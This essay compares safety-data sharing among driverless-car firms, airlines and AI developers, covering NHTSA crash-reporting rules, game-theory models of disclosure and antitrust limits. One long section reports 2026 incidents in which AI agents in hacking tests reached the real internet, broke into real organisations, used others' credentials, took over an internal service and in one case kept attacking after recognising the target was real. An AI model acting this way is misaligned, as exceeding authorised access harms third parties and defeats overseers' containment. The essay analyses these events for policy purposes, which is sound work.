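For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people in 2023 to find out why driverless-car companies don't share crash and near-crash data. The interviewees all worked with such data, each at a different organisation. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half for specialists in automated driving.

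All 12 saw benefits in sharing. One complained that companies' test cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area and "just collect the same data over and over". The 12 did not think privacy was a serious obstacle, because most already blurred the faces of people in the street. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that companies sometimes use privacy as an excuse.

The interviewees worried more about what a competitor could learn from the data. At one company, engineers looking for collisions with cyclists and motorcyclists had begun searching for people lying on the ground, because riders usually end up there. A rival that saw how they had labelled their recordings would learn this method. Crash data could also reveal unreleased sensors or the situations in which the company's software failed. Some recordings would show drivers looking at their phones, which raises the question of who was legally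 responsible.

Companies also spend a lot to make the data useful. A car records a great deal of uneventful driving, and someone has to find and label the dangerous moments. One interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem can be the first to sell the solution.

Sandhaus and colleagues studied only twelve people, too few to represent an industry. They found them through personal contacts, so the participants may be more open than most of their coworkers. All were engineers, researchers or technical managers, and company lawyers might have ranked legal liability above competition. Still, the participants' explanation fits the companies' behaviour. Tools for sharing data already exist, and better tools do not help a company that fears what its data would reveal.

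### Ways to share less than everything

Sandhaus and colleagues propose tools that separate the facts of a dangerous situation from the design of the car involved. For example, companies could add accident-prone road layouts to a shared simulator without including their own software. All companies could then test their cars in the same situations, and regulators could use the results to judge safety. This would protect a company's software, but the company would still give away its knowledge of which situations are dangerous. Several interviewees said that recognising these situations can take more work than finding the solution.

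One interviewee's company was working on *federated learning*, in which each company trains a common model on its own data and shares the improved model but keeps its recordings private. This suits companies that expect to gain about as much as they contribute. A company that believes it is far ahead would have little reason to join, because its competitors would receive its improvements.

The researchers also suggest that universities act as intermediaries. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, who could improve a company's reputation and are less of a competitive threat. But the researchers want universities to accept only agreements that let them publish adequate data. MITRE, by contrast, won the airlines' trust by promising to keep their data confidential. A university that insisted on publication would do more for science but would probably sign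 up fewer companies.

Governments could help pay for preparing safety data and divide it into tiers. Companies would have to share what others need to prevent similar crashes, but could keep information about their designs private. Deciding which tier a recording belongs in would be hard, because a label on it may both help prevent a crash and reveal how the company trains its software.

### What US regulators require

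The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Its current rules, in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), cover two kinds of technology. *Automated driving systems* do all the driving, at least in some conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance* can steer and control speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. A crash counts if the system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

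Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they also have five days to report a crash in which a vehicle needed towing, and until the middle of the next month to report most lesser crashes. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

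NHTSA publishes the reports, but anyone who uses them to rank companies will probably be misled. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to state how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 10. If A's cars drove 10 million miles and B's drove 1 million, A had the lower crash rate, 4 per million miles against B's 10, but the published counts would make A look four times as bad.

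Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. Some receive data automatically from their cars, while others may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. A company with better monitoring can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are just as dangerous. Some reports are incomplete because companies must file them before checking the facts.

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Other engineers would probably learn most from these fields. The rules also define a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report near misses, such as a car stopping just short of a child.

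The 2025 revision made reporting easier. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA's staff often took several days to follow up. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. Most of these changes seem sensible. NHTSA can use the reports to decide where to investigate possible defects, even if other companies learn very little from them.

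### Why the aviation model is hard to copy

The two aviation systems and the crash rules differ in most of their basic features.

| | ASRS | ASIAS | NHTSA crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Individual aviation workers | Airlines and other operators | Named vehicle and technology companies |
| Who receives the data | NASA | MITRE | The regulator |
| Is it compulsory? | No | No | Yes |
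| What it covers | Mistakes, hazards and near misses | Flight records, radar tracks and safety reports | Crashes |
| Can the regulator use it to punish? | No, except for accidents and crimes | No | Yes |
| Who can read it | Anyone, for selected reports | Members, with identities removed | Anyone, except for confidential details |

A driverless-car company reports to an agency that can order its vehicles off the road, so it has good reason to report no more than it must. It would have less reason to hold back if its reports went to a neutral body and it were promised that they would not lead to punishment. NHTSA could still collect crash reports, since the two approaches coexist in aviation, where investigators handle accidents without any promise of leniency and NASA collects reports of near misses. A body like NASA could do the same for near misses involving driverless cars, which NHTSA's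 order does not cover.

But the promise would have to cover more than the regulator's penalties. The ASRS waiver protects a pilot from FAA penalties but not from a lawsuit by an injured passenger. NASA makes its reports less useful in court by removing names and destroying the originals. This works less well for a crash recording, because the position of the cameras could show which company made the car. Lawmakers might have to stop plaintiffs from using the shared copy but still let them obtain the company's own records.

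Airlines may also share safety data because a crash at one can hurt the others. It is hard to measure how many passengers stop flying after a crash and how many just switch airlines, but the 1996 crashes led to new safety targets for the whole industry. A driverless-car crash could frighten customers away from all such cars, or it could send them to a competitor with a better record. A company that could prevent a rival's crash by sharing what it knows would protect its own business in the first case but give up new customers in the second, even though sharing would make people safer in both.

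Crash data helps a driverless-car company improve its product, and this is the hardest difference from aviation to remove. When airlines found the problem at Denver, the solution was a new approach that all of them could use and none could have kept to itself. When a driverless-car company finds a problem, it usually changes its own software, so its cars drive better than before and perhaps better than its competitors' cars. The recordings are therefore commercially valuable, even if they are called "safety data".

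Suppose three companies each need labelled recordings of the same rare crashes. Preparing them costs 6. A company gains 10 if it alone has the recordings, but only 4 if all three have them.

| What the companies do | Result for a company that prepares recordings |
|---|---|
| One prepares them and keeps them | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| One prepares them and must give them away | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| All three prepare their own | 4 − 6 = −2 |
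| All three split the cost and share | 4 − 2 = 2 |

If the law forced companies to give their recordings away, none would have a reason to prepare them. All three companies would gain by splitting the cost, but a company that expects to be the only one with the recordings would rather work alone. One interviewee thought everybody was "hoping they have the only dataset" with the secret information. They can't all be right, and when they are wrong, they pay for the same work three times.

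Car companies have sometimes given away valuable safety knowledge. Sandhaus and colleagues mention that Volvo let others use its seat-belt patent for free. But a seat belt is one part of a car, whereas a driverless-car company sells the driving itself. It seems more realistic to start by sharing data on near misses and road hazards that all companies face, and leave fully labelled training data for later. Airlines also started by sharing combined results, and took eight years to agree to share more detail.

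### Does the comparison extend to AI developers?

The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the interview study to argue that AI companies may also engage in "safety hoarding", keeping safety research private for commercial advantage. The parallel is plausible where a safety method also makes a model more useful. For instance, a developer that learned how to stop its model from cheating on programming tasks would have a better product to sell, and a competitor could copy the method if the developer published it.

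The evidence for AI companies is weaker. The people interviewed for the car study worked with the withheld data and explained why their companies kept it. The essay's few informants were mainly discussing research papers, which are different from incident records. The essay's author also accepts that innocent reasons may explain most of the unpublished work.

The author also notes that driverless-car companies must demonstrate safety before they can deploy their cars, whereas developers of language models did not face the same requirement when the essay appeared in 2025. This weakens the comparison, because safety knowledge is more valuable to a company that cannot sell its product without it. Stricter rules for AI could make the two industries more alike, and the author suggests that AI companies might hold back research now so that they can comply with future rules before their competitors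 do.

How far the comparison holds also depends on what has to be fixed after a failure. If an AI agent exploits a weakness in software that several developers use, they all benefit from the repair, as the airlines did at Denver. If the developer has to change how it trains its model, the lesson may be as valuable to a competitor as a driverless-car company's labelled crash data.

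## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the order of disclosure

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. Before releasing a model, developers use these tests to find out how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called *capture the flag*, the agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. In these cases the agents could reach the real internet and continued hacking there.

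The dates on which each company learned of an incident, told the victims and told the public give some idea of how developers weigh the downsides of disclosure against the value of warning others.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that unknown AI models had hacked it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in one of their security tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while investigating the intrusion. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI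 learned it was responsible by trying to warn the victim. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's working data. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. It published its account on 30 July.

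Within a week, on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two more sets of incidents, both in tests run by outsiders. One involved Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The other involved the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had authorised. Two of these events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved a model from another developer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies that developer in its headline as Anthropic.

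Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), but it may not have volunteered the news. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported the case in The Information, citing unnamed sources. Fortune (2026) says Mann's report came first, but dates it to Thursday, a day after Reuters says Meta confirmed the case.

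Google said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal asked. On 18 September it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Irregular had told Google in late July and the affected organisations that same month, according to BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test*.

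| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from May | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's tests | By 29 July | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
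| OpenAI's model in the UK institute's tests | From 25 July | 3 August | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | By late July | Late July, according to Irregular | During Irregular's investigation | 5 August |
| Google's model in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

Apart from Google, the developers disclosed their incidents soon after discovering them. OpenAI took one day to disclose the Hugging Face incident and six days to disclose what happened in Irregular's tests. Anthropic also took six days. Meta probably took one or two weeks, if Irregular's account is right, and Google took at least seven weeks. Before they were discovered, Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks and Google's for roughly two months. Most of the delay occurred because the developers had not looked at the test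 logs, and a promise to share incidents would not have shortened it.

The table also makes developers look more open than they are, because it can only include incidents that became public. A company that found a similar break-in and kept quiet would be missing unless a contractor, a victim or a journalist revealed it. By the time OpenAI, Meta and Google spoke publicly about their incidents, someone outside each company already knew. Anthropic's disclosure looks the most voluntary, since the victims had noticed nothing and Irregular learned of the incidents from Anthropic.

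But Anthropic also had the advantage of going second. Its post lists ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, such as that Anthropic had found them itself and that its models had gone through an open connection instead of breaking out. Those comparisons may well be fair, but the first company to disclose can't make them, so disclosing is less damaging in this respect when a rival has already published.

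### The same contractor

All three of Anthropic's incidents arose in or around Irregular's test environment, as did Meta's, Google's and one of OpenAI's. The machines should have been offline, but somebody had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic says this happened because of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and that neither knew about the connection until late July.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, so it attacked the real one. OpenAI, Meta and Google each had a similar case. The four developers may have been using the same exercise, and their models may even have attacked the same company, but that is an inference from similar descriptions. An Irregular spokesperson partly supported it, calling Google's case "the same issue that was already reported" in a statement quoted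 by TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. TechRadar adds that Google's may have been the earliest of these break-ins, though Anthropic's first was in April.

The warnings seem to have passed between developers through the contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, mentioning related incidents at other developers, and says it notified "all relevant labs" in late July. The dates suggest that the other developers may have found out because of Anthropic's search, but Irregular was also doing its own investigation, and according to Rediff, its warning to Google was connected with the news about Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic publicly advised other developers to carry out similar reviews.

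Like MITRE in aviation, a contractor that works for several rivals can see a pattern that no single rival can. But Irregular's clients hired it to test models, and the fault it had to report was partly its own. Such a contractor has more to lose than any one client, because all its customers learn of any fault it admits.

### Would an earlier warning have helped?

In OpenAI's case, the most useful warnings stayed inside the company. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert and traced it to a security test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, others found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next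 day.

OpenAI concedes in its report that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, although an OpenAI team had seen them do so in May. An industry-wide reporting system would not have fixed this unless it had made someone at OpenAI write a report that the right person then read.

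Hugging Face might have benefited from a warning too. OpenAI's later investigation found that its agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, about two months before the break-in. OpenAI has no evidence that the two episodes are connected, but if it had spotted the first and reported it, Hugging Face could have watched for such activity. OpenAI did tell one outside company, JFrog, about a flaw in the compromised software, which JFrog develops, on 6 July, one day after the alert. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting such flaws, but OpenAI's staff had no similar routine for deciding whom to warn about the behaviour of agents.

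The argument for early sharing is stronger for Irregular's tests. Anthropic found the incidents within one day of starting its review and notified Irregular three days later. If it had checked its April runs at that speed at the end of the month, Irregular would have heard in early May and might have closed the connection before some or all of Google's runs. The warning would have done Anthropic little commercial harm, because telling Irregular to check that the test machines are offline reveals nothing about how to build a model. But how Irregular would have responded is a guess, and Anthropic could have given this warning only if it was reading its logs in April.

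The best evidence that sharing works is Anthropic's own review, which began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Yet on 25 July, four days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute began a test that went wrong. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them clearly what else they could use it for. Its monitoring caught the problem on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. A general warning that agents may act outside the limits of a test was no substitute for specific instructions about what to check, and OpenAI did not publish its full technical report until 26 August.

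### What happened to those who disclosed

Anthropic's post commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to do their own reviews. But the details OpenAI disclosed also gave its critics more material. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was based on the company's own technical report, and a vaguer report would have produced a milder headline.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day that OpenAI published its 37-page report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out May and June, when the company might have prevented it. OpenAI's report describes those months, but readers have only the company's own account of what its staff knew at the time.

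Meta said much less. In NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), a reporter called its statement "very brief and vague". *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts.

Google argued that it had nothing to announce. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that the safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped by itself each time. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties have invited people to look. Stopping after a break-in is better than carrying on, but the barrier that should have kept the model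 off the internet had still failed.

There is little sign that Google fared worse for waiting. It lost control of the timing, and some observers disputed its account. Willison (2026) joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench". But Google had avoided seven weeks of bad publicity, and by September readers had heard several similar stories. The cases differ in other ways, too. Google says its model stopped in all three incidents, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real. Lawsuits and official inquiries also take longer to develop than press coverage, so comparing coverage leaves out what may be the most serious consequences.

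Irregular came under pressure in August. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all pointed to a misconfiguration involving the company. Irregular replied that no model had escaped from a secure environment and that no issues remained open. At least two large customers publicly supported it. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and OpenAI said it would continue the partnership and contribute to Irregular's planned paper on safe testing.

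OpenAI also suffered a setback that had little to do with publicity. On 25 July it stopped all training of the research model mainly responsible for the attack and of models derived from it. A company that keeps such a problem quiet can avoid the headlines, but it still has to choose between stopping work and risking a repeat.

### When rivals doubt a warning

An ICML 2026 paper, *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, examines why developers might ignore each other's warnings. It assumes two competing developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each developer decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

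The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which developers wait until the risk is too high before they act, because they fear losing their place in the race. In an invented example with two developers, a safety project costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. If both developers carry it out, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 30 percent. A developer that acts alone also loses 40 because its rival gets ahead, so the chance must be above 70 percent. If the evidence puts the chance at 50 percent, the project is worth doing jointly, but neither developer starts it alone.

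The paper's second result is that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify it themselves. A developer gains if its rival slows down, so the rival may suspect it of exaggerating the danger. Suppose the danger is real in 20 of 100 cases, and the developer gives a warning in all 20 and in 60 of the other 80. Only 20 of the 80 warnings are then true, or 25 percent. A rival that will join a project only if at least 30 percent of warnings are true would stay out. If the rival could check the evidence and expose four out of five false warnings, only 12 of those would remain. The share of true warnings would rise to 20 out of 32, or about 63 percent, and the rival would join.

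Distrust does not seem to have been a problem in July. OpenAI was reporting its own failure, which it was unlikely to exaggerate, and Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. Anthropic could also look for similar behaviour in its own logs. The record therefore fits the finding about verification well, but the danger of distrust remains untested. Distrust would matter more if a developer warned that its unreleased model was dangerous and asked other developers to slow down.

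It is harder to tell whether the trap applies here. OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June when they should probably have stopped it, but nothing in the company's report suggests that they were thinking about competitors. The trap better fits the wider argument about slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace, on the grounds that no developer could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did pause some training alone, though a pause to repair a fault sets a developer back less than a lasting slowdown.

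*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about the effect of warnings. In its model the winner takes nearly everything, so a limited disaster may convince developers that the danger is greater without reducing what each gains by deploying first. The paper predicts little change unless something like legal liability alters those gains. After July, developers changed how they ran tests, which is useful but doesn't require them to stop racing to deploy first.

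### Waiting to learn from a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms deciding when to release an AI product that may be unsafe. If a firm releases in the first period, everyone learns whether its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that waits can run a private test, which never flags a safe product but may miss an unsafe one. The two products are likely to share the same faults. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market if the other enters later.

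Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25 percent chance that they are unsafe. The market is worth 100 in each period, and releasing an unsafe product costs its maker 400, or 200 each if both firms release together. In the first column of results, the private test catches 85 percent of dangers and the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. In the second, the test catches every danger and the first firm keeps 90 percent.

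| Choice in the first period | Imperfect test, small lead | Perfect test, large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 25 each | 25 each |
| One releases, the other waits | 20 for the first, 30 for the other | 42.5 for the first, 7.5 for the other |
| Both wait | 23.6 each | 37.5 each |

With the imperfect test and small lead, the firm that releases alone earns 0.75 × (100 + 60) − 0.25 × 400 = 20. The firm that waits sees the result, stays out if it is bad, and earns 0.75 × 40 = 30. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both try to free ride and neither has a release to learn from. Each earns 23.6 by waiting, although each would earn 25 if both released.

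When the test is perfect and the lead is large, each firm does better by releasing, no matter what the other does. So both release and get 25, although they would get 37.5 if both waited for the test. This is a race to the bottom, which Choi and colleagues find more likely when being first is worth more and when the two products are more alike.

They also ask how much of the harm a firm should pay for. If a safe product brings the firm a profit of 1 and its customers a benefit of C, and an unsafe one does harm D, a firm without competitors makes the socially best choice when its liability is

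L = D / (1 + C)

A firm that receives half the benefits, for example, should pay for half the harm. When two firms compete, this liability rule is not enough, because each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

The model's assumption that rivals share faults fits the summer of 2026 very closely, although the developers shared theirs through a contractor and not because their AI models were alike. Anthropic also learned from a rival's bad experience, as the waiting firm does in the model. But there is no sign that it had been delaying its tests until another developer ran into trouble. It had been running them since February 2025 and had already had its own incidents.

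The larger difference is that failures in the model become public automatically. The break-ins happened during tests, and rivals could learn from most of them only if a developer or contractor disclosed them. The model does include private test results, but firms cannot choose to publish them, so it does little to explain Google's silence.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows firms to publish findings about how to make models more capable. In its model, three racing developers get through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If all of them published their findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. Incident reports would not have that effect, since learning about a rival's badly configured test network does not help a developer build a better model.

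The model about early warnings fits the record better than the other one, mainly because Anthropic acted on a warning it could check. Google's seven weeks are closer to the earlier example of buyers who don't know whether a developer has run a test. In August, it was public that Irregular had tested models for several companies, but outsiders couldn't tell that Google had something to report.

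## Sharing within an industry group, and antitrust law

The four developers whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 already had a private channel for warning one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google founded it with Microsoft in 2023, and Meta and Amazon also belong to it. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of their most capable models.

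A closed group can avoid some of the problems of an open repository, but US antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

### What the members share

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year preparing the agreement, deciding what the companies could share and setting up legal protections. The Forum also tried a simpler approach, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

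The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, or harmful material that someone has planted in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it | Who is attacking, and by what method |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control |

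The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a policy brief from May, limits the material to member companies and lists nine purposes for which they may use it, all related to safety or security. Suppose Anthropic reports a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Microsoft may try the prompt on its own models, train them to refuse it and watch for customers who use it. But it may not use the report to persuade a customer that Anthropic's safeguards are poor.

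It is hard to judge how much the members have shared. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update the Frontier Model Forum published in February 2026, reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It also reported that the Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for *dual-use prompts*, requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. In the May brief, the Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements".

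The Forum does not give figures in either document or describe a flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already noted that very few details of the arrangement were public. For now, the only evidence that the sharing works comes from the Forum, which runs it. The Forum could publish a count of its warnings, as NASA does for aviation, without giving attackers anything useful.

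The agreement may also not cover the kind of fault that mattered most in 2026. An agent that breaks out of a test could count as a capability of concern. But the open internet connection in Irregular's tests was a fault in a test network, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It is unclear whether anyone used the Forum to warn the others about the open connection.

The May brief recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other minor events, because a legal duty to report them all could make serious incidents harder to spot. But members can share only what they have noticed, and Google did not learn of its own May incidents until July.

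### Why a closed group is easier to join

Companies have a reason to join a closed group because only members can read its material. With the numbers from the earlier free-riding example, six members who all contribute each get a net benefit of 6 − 4 = 2.

A closed group can still have free riders among its own members. A member that signs the agreement and shares nothing gets 5 from the others' contributions, compared with 2 if it contributes. If the others notice after three months and expel it, its total stays at 5, while a company that contributes every three months has 6 after the third round. Contributing is therefore the better choice if the group lasts and its members can tell who is holding back.

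The group has only six members, so everyone can see who has been silent. But they can't easily tell whether a silent company has found nothing or has found something embarrassing, just as buyers in the earlier example couldn't tell an untested model from one with a bad result.

Disclosure is also less risky in a closed group. A company can report a failure to five competitors without it appearing in the newspapers the next day. Plaintiffs' lawyers are less likely to learn of the report, though a court could still order the company to produce it. In the May brief, the Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position.

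The Forum wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting, because companies would tell it less if doing so created a duty to tell a regulator. This is probably true, but the separation also suits the members, because it lets them decide whether to disclose many near misses. Aviation has a less secretive arrangement, in which pilots get some protection from penalties and the public can read selected reports.

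Disclosing a failure within the group still puts the company at some disadvantage, since its closest competitors learn of it. The limits on how members may use the information help only if members follow them. An engineer who reads how a rival repaired its safeguards can't forget it when she starts work on her next product, and the rival would have trouble proving that she had used it.

Outsiders miss warnings that are shared only among Forum members. Hugging Face is not a member, so if OpenAI had shared a report in May only within the Forum, Hugging Face would not have learned from it that OpenAI's agents were using other people's accounts on its site. Smaller developers may have the same weaknesses as the members without knowing it. Researchers can't check whether the members fixed what they found. Keeping a collection of working jailbreaks secret is sensible, but publishing a summary some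 months later would carry much less risk.

The Forum says it plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. That would help the largest non-members first, although a small company with few security staff may need the warnings more.

### Sharing against an outside threat

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum for a more commercial purpose, to exchange information about competitors that copy their models by distillation (carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). The three companies' terms of service forbid distillation to build a rival product. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

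A person familiar with US officials' estimates said unauthorised distillation was costing American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models this way. The American companies had not yet shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

Sharing is easier when the threat comes from outside. Suppose Anthropic notices that hundreds of new accounts are asking Claude suspiciously similar questions, and tells OpenAI how to recognise them. Anthropic isn't admitting a mistake, because it is the victim. It also benefits if OpenAI blocks the same people, since a cheap copy of an OpenAI model would compete with Claude too.

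Suppose Anthropic discovers that one of its agents has broken into a customer's database. If Anthropic tells OpenAI, it reveals a weakness in its own product and creates a record that the customer's lawyers would want to obtain. The report may help OpenAI prevent a similar accident, but Anthropic takes the larger risk by reporting first and gets little in return unless OpenAI later shares its own incidents.

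Jailbreaks fall somewhere between copying and a company's own accidents. A company that reports a jailbreak admits that its safeguards failed, but an outsider caused the failure, and the same prompt may well work on other companies' models. The Forum mentions jailbreaks and vulnerabilities in its two accounts of the first year, but no accident at a member company. The companies' cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that they would tell one another about their own failures.

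People familiar with the exchange told Bloomberg that it remained limited, even against an outside threat, because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Their caution was understandable, since jointly deciding which customers to turn away is closer to a business decision than to safety research, and the customers in this case were also competitors.

### What competitors may not agree on

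Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only where there is an agreement, so a company that delays its product on its own has not broken this law, even if a competitor then decides to do the same.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts judge such agreements by two main standards. Some agreements, mainly those to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means the companies' reasons make no difference. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

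Good intentions don't protect an agreement that is illegal per se. Two developers who agree on a minimum price for their safest models are fixing prices, even if they do it so that both can afford more safety research. If they agree that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers, they are dividing up the market, even if their aim is to avoid duplicating each other's work.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs can normally recover three times what they lost.

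Exchanging test results carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay a release. Suppose Google and OpenAI compare tests and find that both of their next models give dangerous help with biological weapons. If each company then decides for itself when to release, customers still benefit from competition, because either company can fix its model quickly and release it first. If the two agree that neither will release a model before March, they have limited output. Customers might wait just as long either way, but a court could condemn the agreement without considering the danger that led to it.

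Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, including shared incident reports and testing of each other's models. The antitrust risk comes from other information the companies reveal. A company might report that its agent escaped from a test by using a stolen password. If it adds that it will release the agent on 3 November for $200 a month, competitors can use that information to plan their own prices and release dates. The company could leave out the date and price without making the warning less useful.

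Felstead also examines a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would then stop work on similar models until they had added enough safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the developers come to pause.

| Version | Who decides | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
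| Voluntary pause | Each developer alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, by contract with one another | Considerable, because they agree to limit output |
| Shared auditor | An auditor to whom each developer has made the same promise | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | The government | None |

With a shared auditor, Meta might have to stop work because Google's model had failed, even if Meta's own had passed. A court could see this as an agreement between Meta and Google made through a third party. The developers would have a better defence if the auditor were independent and had no discretion over the results. They could also cite a case about college sports, in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some limits.

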